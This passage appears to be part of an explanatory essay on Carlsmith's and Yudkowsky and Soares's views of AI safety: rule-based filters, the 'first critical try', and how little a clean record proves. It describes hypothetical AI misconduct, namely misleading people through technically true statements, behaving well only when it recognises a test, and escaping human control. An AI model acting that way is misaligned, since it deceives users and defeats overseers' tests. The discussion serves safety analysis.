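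Carlsmith sees a gap in the argument that strange motivations lead to disaster. Such motivations imply strange behaviour on some inputs, but those inputs may never arise, or the behaviour may be harmless. He also complains that people often count bad behaviour under unfamiliar conditions as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

Even without an attacker, a model's own search for ways to reach its goal can find gaps in a filter. If a model works hard towards a long-term goal and a rule against lying blocks the easiest route, the next-best route may be to mislead people with technically true statements. Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. The other is giving the rule the right weight. A model may break a weak rule when enough is at stake, while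 a rule that is too strong may make it too cautious to be of much use.

### Failures that cannot be allowed even once

If developers find faults only when they cause failures, removing 100 faults takes at least 100 failures. That is acceptable when a failure only spoils a label. But if a single failure could kill thousands of people or permanently remove an AI system from human control, fixing the fault afterwards comes too late, and it doesn't help much that the failure was unlikely to happen early.

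A clean record gives surprisingly little assurance about such failures. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible, and a system then runs for t years without a catastrophe. If its conditions of use stay the same, the chance that it gets through another s years is

t / (t + s)

After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten is only 50%. The system would need 99 years without a failure to have a 99% chance of getting through one more. These figures depend on a pessimistic starting assumption. Knowledge of how the system works can justify a better one, but the extra confidence then comes from that knowledge rather than from the record.

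Developers can safely train and test a dangerous AI only where it has no opportunity to do catastrophic harm. If they later give it such an opportunity, its good behaviour has to carry over to the new conditions the first time. Carlsmith calls this the "first critical try". He thinks the task may resemble getting an image classifier to work on unfamiliar photographs, which is often feasible, but he agrees that the required reliability is far higher.

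He suggests making the change as small as possible. Developers would increase a model's capabilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious damage, then test it extensively at that level before trusting it with more. The model would then be no more capable in use than it was in testing, so its new situations need not all be as unfamiliar as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. This works only if the tests are realistic and the model isn't behaving well just because it recognises that it is being tested.

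Milder failures can provide warnings too, if developers take them seriously. MIRI's dialogue describes companies that sent emails from donotreply.com addresses, although they didn't control the domain. They presumably thought any replies would be harmless. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. According to the dialogue, OpenBSD's developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody knows how to exploit it, because a crash proves they have misunderstood their own code.

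AI developers can apply that rule even when they don't expect an attacker. If a self-driving car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, its software still doesn't work as its engineers believed, and the same failure may injure a child another time.

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI systems with strange motivations could be made safe enough. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such systems to refuse power once they are smarter than people, and he wants researchers to look for ways to avoid having to do so.
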